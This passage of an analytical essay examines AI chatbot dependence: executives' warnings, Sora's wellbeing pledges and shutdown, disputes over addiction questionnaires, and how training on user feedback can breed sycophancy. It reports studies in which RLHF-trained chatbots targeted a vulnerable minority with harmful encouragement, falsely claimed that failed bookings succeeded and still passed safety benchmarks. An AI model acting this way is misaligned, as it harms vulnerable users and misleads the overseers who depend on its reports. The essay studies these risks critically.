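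Critics noticed the awkward timing. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* points out that by restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI was catering to the people who relied heavily on ChatGPT. PC Gamer complained that Altman had handed the problem to society. Withdrawing a model overnight also harms the people who depend on it. But Altman said the company would decide when to retire GPT-4o partly by watching how many people still used it, which makes each dependent user a reason to keep it available. When OpenAI moved to retire it in February 2026, Fortune (2026) found some users trying to keep using the model by setting up their own versions through OpenAI's interface for programmers.

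Altman later pointed to the difficulty of designing one product for everybody. Futurism's *Going on the Record* describes his reply to Elon Musk, who had told people not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT. Altman wrote that almost a billion people use it, that some of them may be very fragile, and that Musk complained about too many restrictions one day and too few the next.

### Sora, the app that came with a warning

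OpenAI made its most specific promises about addiction when it launched Sora, a social app with a feed of short AI-generated videos into which users could insert themselves and their friends. The app resembled TikTok more than ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), published on 30 September, said that "doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and RL-sloptimized feeds" were "top of mind". The last phrase means streams of low-quality AI video that reinforcement learning has tuned to hold people's attention. In his own launch post, *Sora 2*, Altman wrote that the team was aware of "how addictive a service like this could become".

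The two posts made several commitments:

- OpenAI would not optimise the feed for time spent, and would favour videos likely to inspire people to make their own.
- The app would periodically ask users about their wellbeing and offer to adjust their feed.
- Teenagers would have a default daily limit on how many videos they saw in the feed.
- The only plan for making money was to charge for extra videos when demand exceeded computing power.
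- Most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better for using Sora. If they did not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed it would close the service.

The six-month test is unusual, since few companies name a condition for closing their own product. Its weakness is that it refers only to "most" users, so a product could badly harm one in ten and still pass easily. Dependence is a harm that might concentrate in such a minority. Altman also made an exception for anyone who "truly" wanted to doomscroll and be angry. Sora would help them do it, because he did not want to be paternalistic about what counts as time well spent.

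OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) again promised to favour creativity over passive scrolling, but listed views, likes and comments among the signals its ranking system might use. A feed can use those signals without maximising the time people spend on it. Users had no way of checking whether the system prioritised creativity or time spent when the two conflicted.

OpenAI never had to show whether it would keep its promise, because Sora was expensive and losing popularity, which made it easy to give up. The promise would have been tested if the app had been popular, profitable and bad for people. Sora reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen by 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026, six days short of six months after the app's launch. In a statement reported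 in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), the company cited focus and growing demand for computing power, and did not mention users' wellbeing. The app closed on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

### Suleyman on AI that seems conscious

In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, warned on 19 August 2025 of a system that imitates consciousness so well that people wrongly believe it is conscious (Suleyman, 2025). He called its arrival "inevitable and unwelcome". He wrote that developers could build one within two or three years by combining fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, claims of experience and the appearance of having its own goals.

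Suleyman's main fear is that people will campaign for the rights of machines, and he mentions further dependence as one of several side effects. But he also thinks people may start to seek the approval of an assistant that remembers them for years and can comment on how they have changed and improved. He wants AI that always presents itself as AI, never claims to feel guilt or jealousy, and never says that it suffers. He also suggests building in moments that break the illusion, perhaps as a legal requirement.

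These rules are more concrete than Altman's, and an outsider could test whether a product follows them. One of the farewells in the companion-app experiment, "I exist solely for you, remember?", would probably fail. But the rules would do little for the role-players who describe themselves as addicted, because people can be absorbed in a story they know is fiction.

In the same essay, Suleyman says he is "fixated on building the most useful and supportive AI companion imaginable", and he describes memory and autonomy as the capabilities that will make AI valuable to billions of people. So he faces the problem that OpenAI had found in GPT-4o's memory, on a larger scale. His rules restrict what the companion may claim about itself but don't limit how indispensable it may become to users.

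### Amodei on harm through ordinary business

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* is about "powerful AI", which he defines as systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He sorts the dangers of such systems into five groups and includes addiction in the fifth, "indirect effects", which he calls a catchall for unknown unknowns.

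Even if AI attacks nobody and no government uses it for oppression, Amodei writes, a lot could go wrong "via normal business incentives and nominally consensual transactions". He sees early hints of this in AI psychosis, suicides and romantic relationships with AI. He asks whether a powerful AI might invent a religion and convert millions, whether most people could end up "addicted" in some way to AI interactions, and whether people could end up "puppeted" by an AI that watches their every move and tells them what to do and say at all times.

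Anthropic's chief executive poses these as questions, and the scare quotes around "addicted" are his own. Near the start of the essay, he says nothing in it is meant to communicate certainty or even likelihood, so it would be wrong to cite the passage as his forecast that most people will become addicts.

Amodei does not explain how ordinary business would produce this result, but it is easy to imagine. Suppose an assistant helps someone word an awkward message to their boss. It works, so they ask again the next week. The company sees that people value the feature and improves it, and a competitor offers one that listens to meetings and suggests replies in real time. After a few years, AI drafts almost everything this person says at work. Nobody deceived them, and they would defend each purchase. But they never decided on the overall result, which may be why Amodei calls such transactions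 only "nominally" consensual.

Altman seems to have a similar worry. In October 2025, he discussed on *Conversations with Tyler* why AI that persuades people by accident concerns him more than a deliberate takeover (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*).

Being puppeted is an extreme case of handing over one's judgement rather than an addiction. Amodei says it might even lead to a "good" life, though one without freedom or pride in accomplishment. This is a problem for Altman's six-month test, because someone whose assistant steers them into a better job and a calmer marriage would report that their life had improved.

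Amodei wants to make sure that models serve users' long-term interests in a way that "thoughtful people would endorse". He connects this to improving the written constitution that Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour. He and Altman disagree about who should judge what is good for users, although neither mentions it. Altman lets users define their own wellbeing, which protects their freedom but leaves the puppeted user unprotected. Amodei's standard would protect that user, but somebody has to decide who counts as thoughtful, and at present the company does.

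Amodei also blames business incentives but proposes to change the model, which does not address those incentives very well. A well-behaved model would help, but the company that sells it also decides what good behaviour is, how to measure it, and how much revenue to give up for it. He spends two sentences on this remedy, compared with five numbered points on job losses. In his discussion of jobs, he mentions that many people find it easier to talk to AI than to a therapist, and that his sister found Claude's bedside manner better than her doctors' during a difficult pregnancy. He offers these examples as evidence of what AI can do, but does not connect them to emotional reliance, which begins in much the same way.

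### Their reasons for continuing

All of these developers appeal to benefits. Amodei expects a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade, and Murati spoke of weighing a technology's value against its risks. But a benefit can help justify addictive design only if it comes from the same use as the harm, and most of these do not. A model can search for new drugs without remembering personal details about its users, so the value of medical research cannot justify a chatbot that people struggle to stop using. Altman claimed a more relevant benefit in August 2025, when he wrote that many people were already getting value from ChatGPT as a sort of therapist or life coach. If he is right, removing the features that create reliance would take support away from people who have no other source of it.

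The claim that others would build it anyway does little to justify addictive design. Amodei, who has since called for a slower pace, argues in the essay that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast", and that if every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. The blogger TheZvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that this amounts to a commitment to racing. Whatever the argument's merits for military power, a country does not fall behind because its chatbots let users end conversations easily.

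Suleyman writes that anyone with a laptop and some cloud credits will be able to give a model a seemingly conscious personality by describing it in plain English. One company's restraint will therefore not prevent such products from being made. This does not justify that company making one itself, and Suleyman uses the point to argue for common rules across the industry.

A third reason is that early builders can influence norms. In Fast Company Middle East's *It's going to transform all of our lives* (2023), Murati said that OpenAI released its models so that people could work out how to adapt "before they become extremely powerful". Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that OpenAI launched the Sora app to "co-evolve society with the technology". Amodei hopes that publishing documents like Claude's constitution will start a "race to the top"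 among companies.

This reason fits addiction better than the others, because dependence develops through use and developers cannot fully observe it before release. However, early release reveals sudden failures much better than slow ones. A chatbot that insults people may make the news the same day, while one that gradually replaces their friends may take years to attract attention. The strategy also assumes that a company can correct what it finds. With GPT-4o, users' attachment got in the way, and within days OpenAI reversed its decision to withdraw the model. Others think the company moves too fast. Six weeks after Sora's launch, *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025) reported a complaint that OpenAI was releasing products without the guardrails they needed.

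Altman gave the bluntest reason in October 2026, when an interviewer from Politico asked how OpenAI's approach to safety differed from Anthropic's. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening* (2026) quotes him as replying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for what the technology offers and for leaving people with agency. He was defending light regulation, and the bad things he mentioned were major hacks, scams and misuse. He would not accept a trade-off that prevented all of these, because he believes people will do far more good than bad with AI. He made an exception for "the really catastrophic risks", including a serious loss of control to AI.

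Altman was not talking about addiction, and his argument does not transfer to it easily. He values the benefits and people's agency, but with hacks and scams that means the agency of users who might abuse the product, whereas addictive design weakens users' own agency. Someone who wants to stop and feels unable to has less freedom because of the product, so appealing to freedom cannot settle whether the harm is acceptable. His more cautious statements do not cover addiction either. In September 2026 he told Axios that progress on safety would now set the pace of OpenAI's releases, but he meant keeping control of very capable models.

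### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some people suspect that developers use warnings like these to sell their products. A developer who says that AI might enslave its users also implies that it is astonishingly good, and a company that worries in public looks more trustworthy than one that doesn't. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry, summed up Altman's October remark as "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful".

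Harlan Stewart, whom TheZvi quotes, describes much of Amodei's essay as the industry's usual "messaging strategy", in which companies caricature their critics, dismiss their arguments as theoretical, and demand proof of danger instead of offering proof of safety. Stewart is writing about the risk that AI destroys the world, but demanding proof of danger would also work against warnings about addiction. A company can say that it takes dependence seriously, call for more research, and keep selling the product in the meantime.

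The launch of Sora is the best evidence for the charge. OpenAI used its warning about addiction to help promote Sora, saying in the same post that it was optimistic Sora would be "a healthier platform for entertainment and creativity" than those already available.

Amodei replies in a footnote that Anthropic has been consistent, arguing for a cautious, evidence-based approach both when talk of AI risk was popular and after it became unpopular. TheZvi, who dislikes much of the essay, agrees that it is entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before. Amodei adds that many people told him to stop criticising government policy because it could lead to unfavourable treatment, and that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year he ignored them. That rise suggests that speaking out did not seriously harm the company, so we learn little about whether he would have continued if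 it had. His criticism was also about regulation and export controls, not addiction.

The charge that these warnings are marketing fits some much worse than others. OpenAI put its remarks on emotional reliance on the twentieth page of a technical document, an unlikely place for advertising. A warning can also be both self-serving and true, so it is better to judge a company by what it gives up after a warning than by its motives. OpenAI gave up little by adding break reminders and doing research, and restoring GPT-4o pleased paying customers. Retiring the model in 2026 while attached users protested looks more like a sacrifice, although by then OpenAI had already said that the timing would depend on how many people were still using it.

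## The view that addiction is the wrong diagnosis and adults should choose

Critics of the industry and the executives they criticise both talk about addiction. Some psychologists think this is the wrong word, because nobody has shown that heavy chatbot use works like an addiction, and the usual questionnaires would classify people as addicted to almost anything. Other sceptics care more about freedom than about the diagnosis. Many people value what chatbots give them, and these sceptics think adults are entitled to it even if a psychologist disapproves. Someone can accept one argument without the other, as a psychologist would who rejects the diagnosis but still wants to ban chatbots from manipulating users when they say goodbye.

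### How a questionnaire turns a habit into an illness

*People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) argues that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and difficulty functioning, and that research on chatbots had not provided it. The paper found at least four scales for measuring ChatGPT addiction, all based on the criteria for substance use disorders. In Bursa's *Study: AI chatbots are not addictive* (2025), a Romanian newspaper report, Ciudad-Fernández compares this method to diagnosing dance addiction with the criteria for heroin. Researchers have kept producing scales, and *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a review from May 2026, counts at least seven, each with only a few studies behind it.

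Questionnaires about AI dependency can count ordinary frustration as a symptom of addiction. *Perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI dependency* surveyed 1,869 university students in Changde, China, on how far they agreed with statements such as "I get frustrated or irritable when I am unable to use generative AI". If the statement were about alcohol, agreement would suggest withdrawal. But a student whose essay is due at midnight may agree because the assistant went down at ten, and would say the same about a broken laptop. The scale averages this answer with ten others, so the student's dependency score rises either way. Someone who gets irritable without a chatbot on a beach holiday may well have a problem, but their answer to this question would look the same as the student's.

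Satchell and colleagues (2020), in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire*, reworded scales for social media addiction to be about friends. One original item, quoted in The Psychologist, was about spending more time on Facebook than intended, and the new version was about spending more time with friends than intended. According to the University of Derby, a standard scoring procedure classed 558 of the 807 participants (69%) as addicted to their offline friends. The questionnaire was not entirely serious, but it does discredit the scoring.

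Ciudad-Fernández does not deny that some people have a real problem. He later led a study of social media use among 190,335 pupils aged 11 to 15 in 40 countries. Diari Valencia's *UV debunks myth about social media* reports that, as in his earlier Spanish survey, thinking about social media a lot and wanting more of it were poor signs of a problem. Better signs were trying to cut down and failing, having serious arguments about social media use, and lying about time spent online.

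By those standards, some chatbot users do have a problem. The Reddit user who reinstalled a companion app every time they deleted it, for example, had tried to cut down and failed. The scientific dispute is therefore mostly about how many such people there are and whether "addiction" describes them well. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, think a behavioural-addiction framework could fit. Their paper is a viewpoint based on emerging clinical observations, so it does not supply the evidence that the sceptics ask for.

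Borrowed scales can also miss dependent users. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, young adults who considered themselves dependent typically disagreed even with the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots", and strongly disagreed that they couldn't bear to lose access. They differed from other users in how often they used a chatbot and how much their use had grown, but not in how long their sessions lasted. So a scale may label the student with the midnight deadline as ill and overlook someone who can't choose a restaurant without asking ChatGPT. This supports the sceptics' doubts about the scales, but it also means that a low score is weak evidence that someone doesn't have a problem.

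People's own reports of addiction are also an unreliable guide. To Vima describes an experiment in which researchers encouraged some of 824 adults to think of their Instagram use as addictive. Most of them readily adopted the label, including many with no real symptoms. Years of headlines may have had the same effect on chatbot users, which is a reason for caution about studies of those who call themselves addicted. Ciudad-Fernández and his co-authors also worry that the label will lead to stigma, unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

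### Whether dependence makes teenagers unhappy

Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, surveyed 3,843 Chinese pupils (average age 13) twice, about half a year apart. They measured depression, anxiety and dependence on AI each time, then tested whether depression and anxiety predicted later changes in AI dependence, and vice versa.

Depression predicted later dependence on AI, with a coefficient of 0.10. If two pupils started out equally dependent but one scored one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher on depression, that pupil later scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on dependence. The coefficient for anxiety was 0.08. The coefficients for dependence predicting later depression and anxiety were both 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Using AI to escape problems or to avoid being alone also predicted later dependence,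 while using it for entertainment or information did not. Huang and colleagues concluded that "excessive panic about AI dependence is currently unnecessary".

The result fits the theory of compensatory use. *The adaptive ecological trap* explains that, under this theory, people may overuse a technology to make up for something missing in their lives, not because the technology is addictive. If so, taking away the chatbot would not solve the original problem.

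But the study is weaker support than it seems. Its definition of AI included Siri, smart speakers and service robots, so it is limited evidence about today's companion apps. Its dates are also puzzling, because the paper places the surveys in the spring and autumn semesters of 2022, but the definition of AI that pupils read mentions ChatGPT, released that November, and ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot released in 2023.

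Sceptics face a more awkward problem, because Huang and colleagues adapted their dependence scale from smartphone addiction scales, and Ciudad-Fernández objects to this kind of borrowing. Pupils rated five statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree"), and the researchers counted anyone averaging above 2 as dependent. A pupil who chose 2 for four statements and 3 for the last would average 2.2 and count as dependent, despite disagreeing with four of the five statements. By this measure, dependence rose from 17% to 24% between the surveys. Sceptics have good reason to distrust those figures, but the scale is then also too crude to show that dependence does teenagers no harm.

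There is little other long-term research. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a September 2026 review, describes long-term evidence on adolescents as especially limited.

Even if later studies confirm Huang's result, that would not show the products are harmless. If unhappy teenagers are the most likely to become dependent, manipulative design will tend to affect the people least able to resist it.

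### Earlier alarms about new media

In 1941, the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Adults later had similar fears about comics, television and video games. Radio addiction never became a recognised disorder, and a parent today would probably be pleased to see a child absorbed in a radio play.

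Video games turned out differently, because the World Health Organization eventually recognised gaming disorder. As Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues note in their study of Spanish pupils, its definition matches only two of the six features in the components model of addiction. It includes impaired control and significant difficulty functioning, which correspond to relapse and conflict, but has no direct equivalent of salience, tolerance, mood change or withdrawal. Most of the alarm about games concerned ordinary players, but a minority had a real problem, and the same could easily be true of chatbots.

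Some of the current alarm deserves the sceptics' scorn. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) suggests that growing dependence on chatbots may be "a slippery slope toward species suicide". It cites, as the clearest possible warning, ChatGPT's answer when asked how it would take over the world. A chatbot will usually write a takeover plan if asked for one, so the answer is not evidence about addiction. *Are we overpathologizing everyday life?* (Billieux and colleagues) warned years earlier that calling too many everyday activities addictions would lead people to dismiss the whole field. Those harmed would include people who need treatment.

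### Whether companions relieve loneliness

The case for benefit starts with *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and other researchers, some of whom also ran the study of manipulative farewells. In one experiment, a single session with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Participants underestimated how much it would help. In a further week-long study, the companion consistently reduced loneliness. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit.

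These results are good evidence of short-term relief. But matching one conversation with another person is a much lower standard than matching a friendship, and a week is too short to tell whether people start to neglect their friends. In month-long trials, people who used the chatbot more tended to end up lonelier.

Surveys of longer-term users have had mixed results. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* studied older people in Guangzhou, China. Those who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not, and the difference was larger among people with fewer human connections. But among the companionship users, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier, even after the researchers accounted for frequency of use. A large Japanese study cited in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic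 emotional dependence* found that the link between companion use and wellbeing was strongest among very lonely people. Neither result establishes causation, since loneliness may lead people to become dependent.

An AI product that brings relief now can still lead to dependence later, just as a drink that calms a nervous person at a party can be the start of a drinking problem. Sceptics can fairly reply that people also rely on antidepressants, walking sticks and their friends, and that reliance is harmful only when it makes life worse overall. Testing whether it does requires studies lasting years.

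### What adults may choose for themselves

Many users don't think they need protecting. Some describe their companions as soothing, even sacred, "like a diary that talks back", according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026). The article also suggests that companions can help housebound people feel less alone and give people with autism or social anxiety a safe place to practise conversation. Some users grieved when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Although critics may see dependence in that grief, it doesn't prove that the companionship was bad for them, since people also grieve when a friend moves away.

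John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic defence of such choices. Mill argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. By the same reasoning, a sceptic can say that friends may argue with someone who spends every evening with an AI partner, but nobody should stop that person.

OpenAI has adopted a similar principle. In September 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the company wanted to "treat our adult users like adults". ChatGPT would not flirt by default, for instance, but an adult who asked for flirtation should get it. In October he said that OpenAI had mitigated serious mental health issues and could therefore relax its restrictions, and he promised erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI missed that date and postponed the feature again in March 2026, saying other work had higher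 priority. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely.

The principle that adults should choose is a better defense of content than of addictive design. A product that gives an adult the erotic story they asked for respects their choice, but one that answers a goodbye with a guilt-inducing reply works against their choice to leave. Anyone who takes adult freedom seriously should therefore object to manipulative farewells and obstructive deletion screens at least as strongly as the industry's critics do.

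Consent is harder to judge when the product has helped create the user's wish to keep using it. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with "Day", a companion chatbot that pursued a hidden goal in each conversation. The researchers then revealed the goals. Some participants felt empowered, while others lost their enthusiasm and felt manipulated. The study was small, and the researchers had built in the hidden goals on purpose, but it suggests that some people's willingness to continue depends on not knowing how the product steers them.

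Sceptics can answer that friends, novels and advertisements shape our wishes too, and that if outside influence invalidated consent, nobody could consent to anything. This is right, but people accept only some influences once they understand them. Someone may keep enjoying an AI companion after learning that it tries to cheer them up, but feel cheated to learn that it tries to delay their goodbyes. Yun and colleagues propose letting users ask what a chatbot is trying to do and change that goal. This would leave the decision with the user, as sceptics want, while making it better informed.

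Even Mill denied that people should be free to sell themselves into slavery, because that choice gives up the freedom that justifies respecting choices. Very little chatbot use comes close to this, but the same reasoning supports helping users who want to stop and can't.

Mill also excluded children, and most people who defend adult choice do the same. *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* reports that Character.AI capped use by under-18s at two hours a day and banned open-ended chats while phasing out teenagers' access. Young users responded with panic and with grief at losing "the only 'person' who listens". Sceptics can fairly object that such a ban takes something away from lonely teenagers without giving them anyone else to talk to. That is a reason to offer them better support, but it does not show that a 14-year-old can consent to a product built to keep them talking.

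Separating adults from minors also has drawbacks for adults. Altman said that when OpenAI was unsure of a user's age, ChatGPT would default to the version for under-18s, and that some adults might have to show identification. He acknowledged that this would compromise their privacy but thought the trade-off was worthwhile.

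## Whether training on users' reactions teaches a model to foster dependence

Developers can train a chatbot to give more replies like those that users approved of or kept talking after, and treat those reactions as adults' own choices. But a model can gain approval either by being more useful or by exploiting whatever a particular user finds hard to resist, and a count of thumbs-ups doesn't distinguish the two. There is good evidence that this training can produce flattery. The evidence that it produces dependence is much weaker, partly because companies publish figures on how much people use their chatbots but very little on whether those people could stop.

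### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

Some reactions are deliberate, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a choice between two replies. Others are by-products of use, such as whether the user sends another message, asks for a different reply, or comes back the next day. Companies may be tempted to train on the by-products because they come free with every conversation, while raters must be paid for each judgement.

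The developer first uses these records to fit a reward model. A thumbs-up or a further message involves no comparison between two replies, so the reward model estimates how likely that reaction is, given the conversation and the reply. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to make the following quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

- x is the conversation so far, including anything the product has stored about the user, and y is the chatbot's reply.
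- r(x, y) is the reward, meaning the reward model's score for that reply in that conversation.
- π is the chatbot in training, written as a set of probabilities. π(y|x) is the chance that it gives reply y in conversation x.
- E is the average over many conversations and over the replies that the chatbot gives in them.
- π₀ is the model as it was before this stage of training.
- KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot has drifted from that original. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the chatbot's replies, and it equals zero when the two models behave identically.
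- β is the price of drifting. A high β keeps the chatbot close to the original, and a low β lets it chase the reward.

Developers include the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for text that resembles what people have rated. Without the penalty, training could push the chatbot towards strange replies that happen to get high scores.

If training worked perfectly, the chance of each reply would end up proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), which is its original chance multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If a flattering reply scores 0.1 more than a candid one and β is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the flattering reply over the candid one by e², or about seven. A slight bias in people's reactions can therefore become a strong tendency in the model, because the penalty limits how much training changes the chatbot but not which replies the reward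 favors.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in this ideal case, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. It suggests that sycophancy comes from people's preferences rather than from errors in the reward model. Real training only approximates the ideal, but the finding implies that a more accurate reward model would not help, because it would only predict more accurately that people enjoy flattery.

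### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable to flattery and approve of it 95% of the time, while the rest find it irritating and approve of it 60% of the time. Both groups approve of candid replies 70% of the time. The table shows the average approval for three ways a model could behave.

| Behaviour | Ordinary users (98%) | Vulnerable users (2%) | Average approval |
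|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter everyone | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.607 |
| Be candid with everyone | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| Flatter only the vulnerable | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.705 |

A chatbot that has to treat all users alike does best by being candid. Flattering everyone would work better only if more than about 29% of users were vulnerable. But a chatbot that can tell users apart does best by flattering the vulnerable ones, so training favours a model that can identify and flatter them.

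Average approval rises by only half a percentage point, which a company might not notice. But in a conversation with a vulnerable user, flattery raises the chance of approval by 25 points, and that incentive is the same however few vulnerable users there are. Their small number protects them only if the training data includes too few of them for the pattern to show up.

Adding the penalty for drift makes the result more worrying. Suppose the original model flatters everyone 10% of the time and β is 0.1. By the formula above, the trained model would flatter ordinary users about 4% of the time and vulnerable users about 58% of the time. The average across all users would fall from 10% to 5%. A company that tested the model on typical users would conclude that training had made it less sycophantic.

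This can happen without the model having any concept of vulnerability. It only needs a cue that predicts the reaction, such as a stored memory of long nightly conversations or a remark about having nobody else to talk to. But the example is about approval, and someone can enjoy flattery without depending on it. The link to dependence is closer when the company rewards the model for return visits, since people who can't stay away return most reliably.

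### Whether models find the vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained the chatbot on this feedback over several rounds.

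In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft, and approved when it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Also within a few rounds, it was claiming that failed bookings had gone through.

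The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward the model for encouraging harmful behavior. They gave those users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and described the rest as independent. The trained model encouraged the 2% to do harmful things and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not say that anyone was gullible. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored about the same as before training, much as one would expect from the invented example.

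Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked well. First, they mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total in some runs. In the therapy setting this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. That often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

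Reading the model's reasoning would not reliably have exposed the problem either. When the researchers let the model reason in writing before replying, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The study's main weakness is that its simulated users behaved as the researchers had instructed. It shows that a model can learn through training to identify users who reward harmful replies, but not how many such users exist. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users behave this way, which seems plausible. Their models were also small and are now old. The largest was the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. A more capable model would presumably be better at telling users apart, though it might also respond better to safety training.

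The study gives a good reason to worry more about training on feedback from users than from paid raters. A chatbot can draw on everything a user has told it to exploit that user's weaknesses, but it usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters tend to share.

### What happened when Chai rewarded longer conversations

Companies had already begun training on real users' behaviour. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment on Chai, one of the companion apps in the later study of manipulative farewells. They labelled a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it, and trained a small reward model to predict that label.

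Without being retrained, the chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score. In short tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer. Star ratings were much less useful for training the model that scored replies, since 84% of ratings were already the maximum of four stars.

The researchers then ran a 30-day test comparing three reward models with no reward model at all. Each group started with at least 10,000 new users.

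| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative, so a 30% increase would turn a retention rate of 10% into 13%.

Avoiding replies that users wanted to replace raised retention twice as much as prolonging conversations did, while barely changing conversation length. This is what one would expect if most people return because the product has improved. But combining the two rewards raised retention the most, so a company that cared only about retention would still have a reason to prolong conversations.

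Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer. They did not report whether users were glad they spent the extra time, or whether any had been trying to cut down. The experiment therefore shows that a company can increase use with a simple reward model and its own chat logs, but not whether the extra use was good for users.

### Meta's characters

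Meta later did this on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers' stated goal was to improve the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement. Breadth is roughly the share of days in a test week on which the average user talks to a character, and depth is how much people use the characters if they use them at all.

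After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight new versions on randomly chosen users for a week each. Seven of them increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Meta's main reward came from trained raters, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Meta also trained models to predict users' reactions, including whether someone would give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes. It found these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common, so the reward favoured flattery. They rarely gave one to a clarifying question, so the reward also favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. Meta used the predictions only to help choose example replies for an earlier stage of training.

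Version 12 shows what happens when a developer trains a model too hard on a reward. On samples of users' conversations, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. Yet depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Training had pushed the model towards replies whose high scores no longer predicted what users would do. Meta now tries to keep the share of comparisons that a new version wins below 65%.

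Meta caught this failure because it measured engagement separately from the reward. It could not have caught a similar gap between engagement and users' wellbeing, because its main measures of the replies, such as length, emojis, refusals and preachy tone, don't show whether people wished they used the characters less.

A smaller experiment suggests that a chatbot can keep unwanted habits that training does not reward. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so the reward could not favour emojis. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Clinginess might spread in the same way if the training conversations are full of it, although Meta did not test that.

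The penalty for drifting offered less protection than the formula suggests, because Meta compared the model with a running average of the original and later versions, which changed during training.

None of this shows that Meta's characters made people dependent. Some of the gains came from features that people may simply have enjoyed, such as characters that could send pictures. But Meta included long-running conversations in the training data partly to improve "power user retention". Dependence is most likely among heavy users, so it would have been worth checking how they were doing.

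### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Users soon complained that it praised them excessively. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version.

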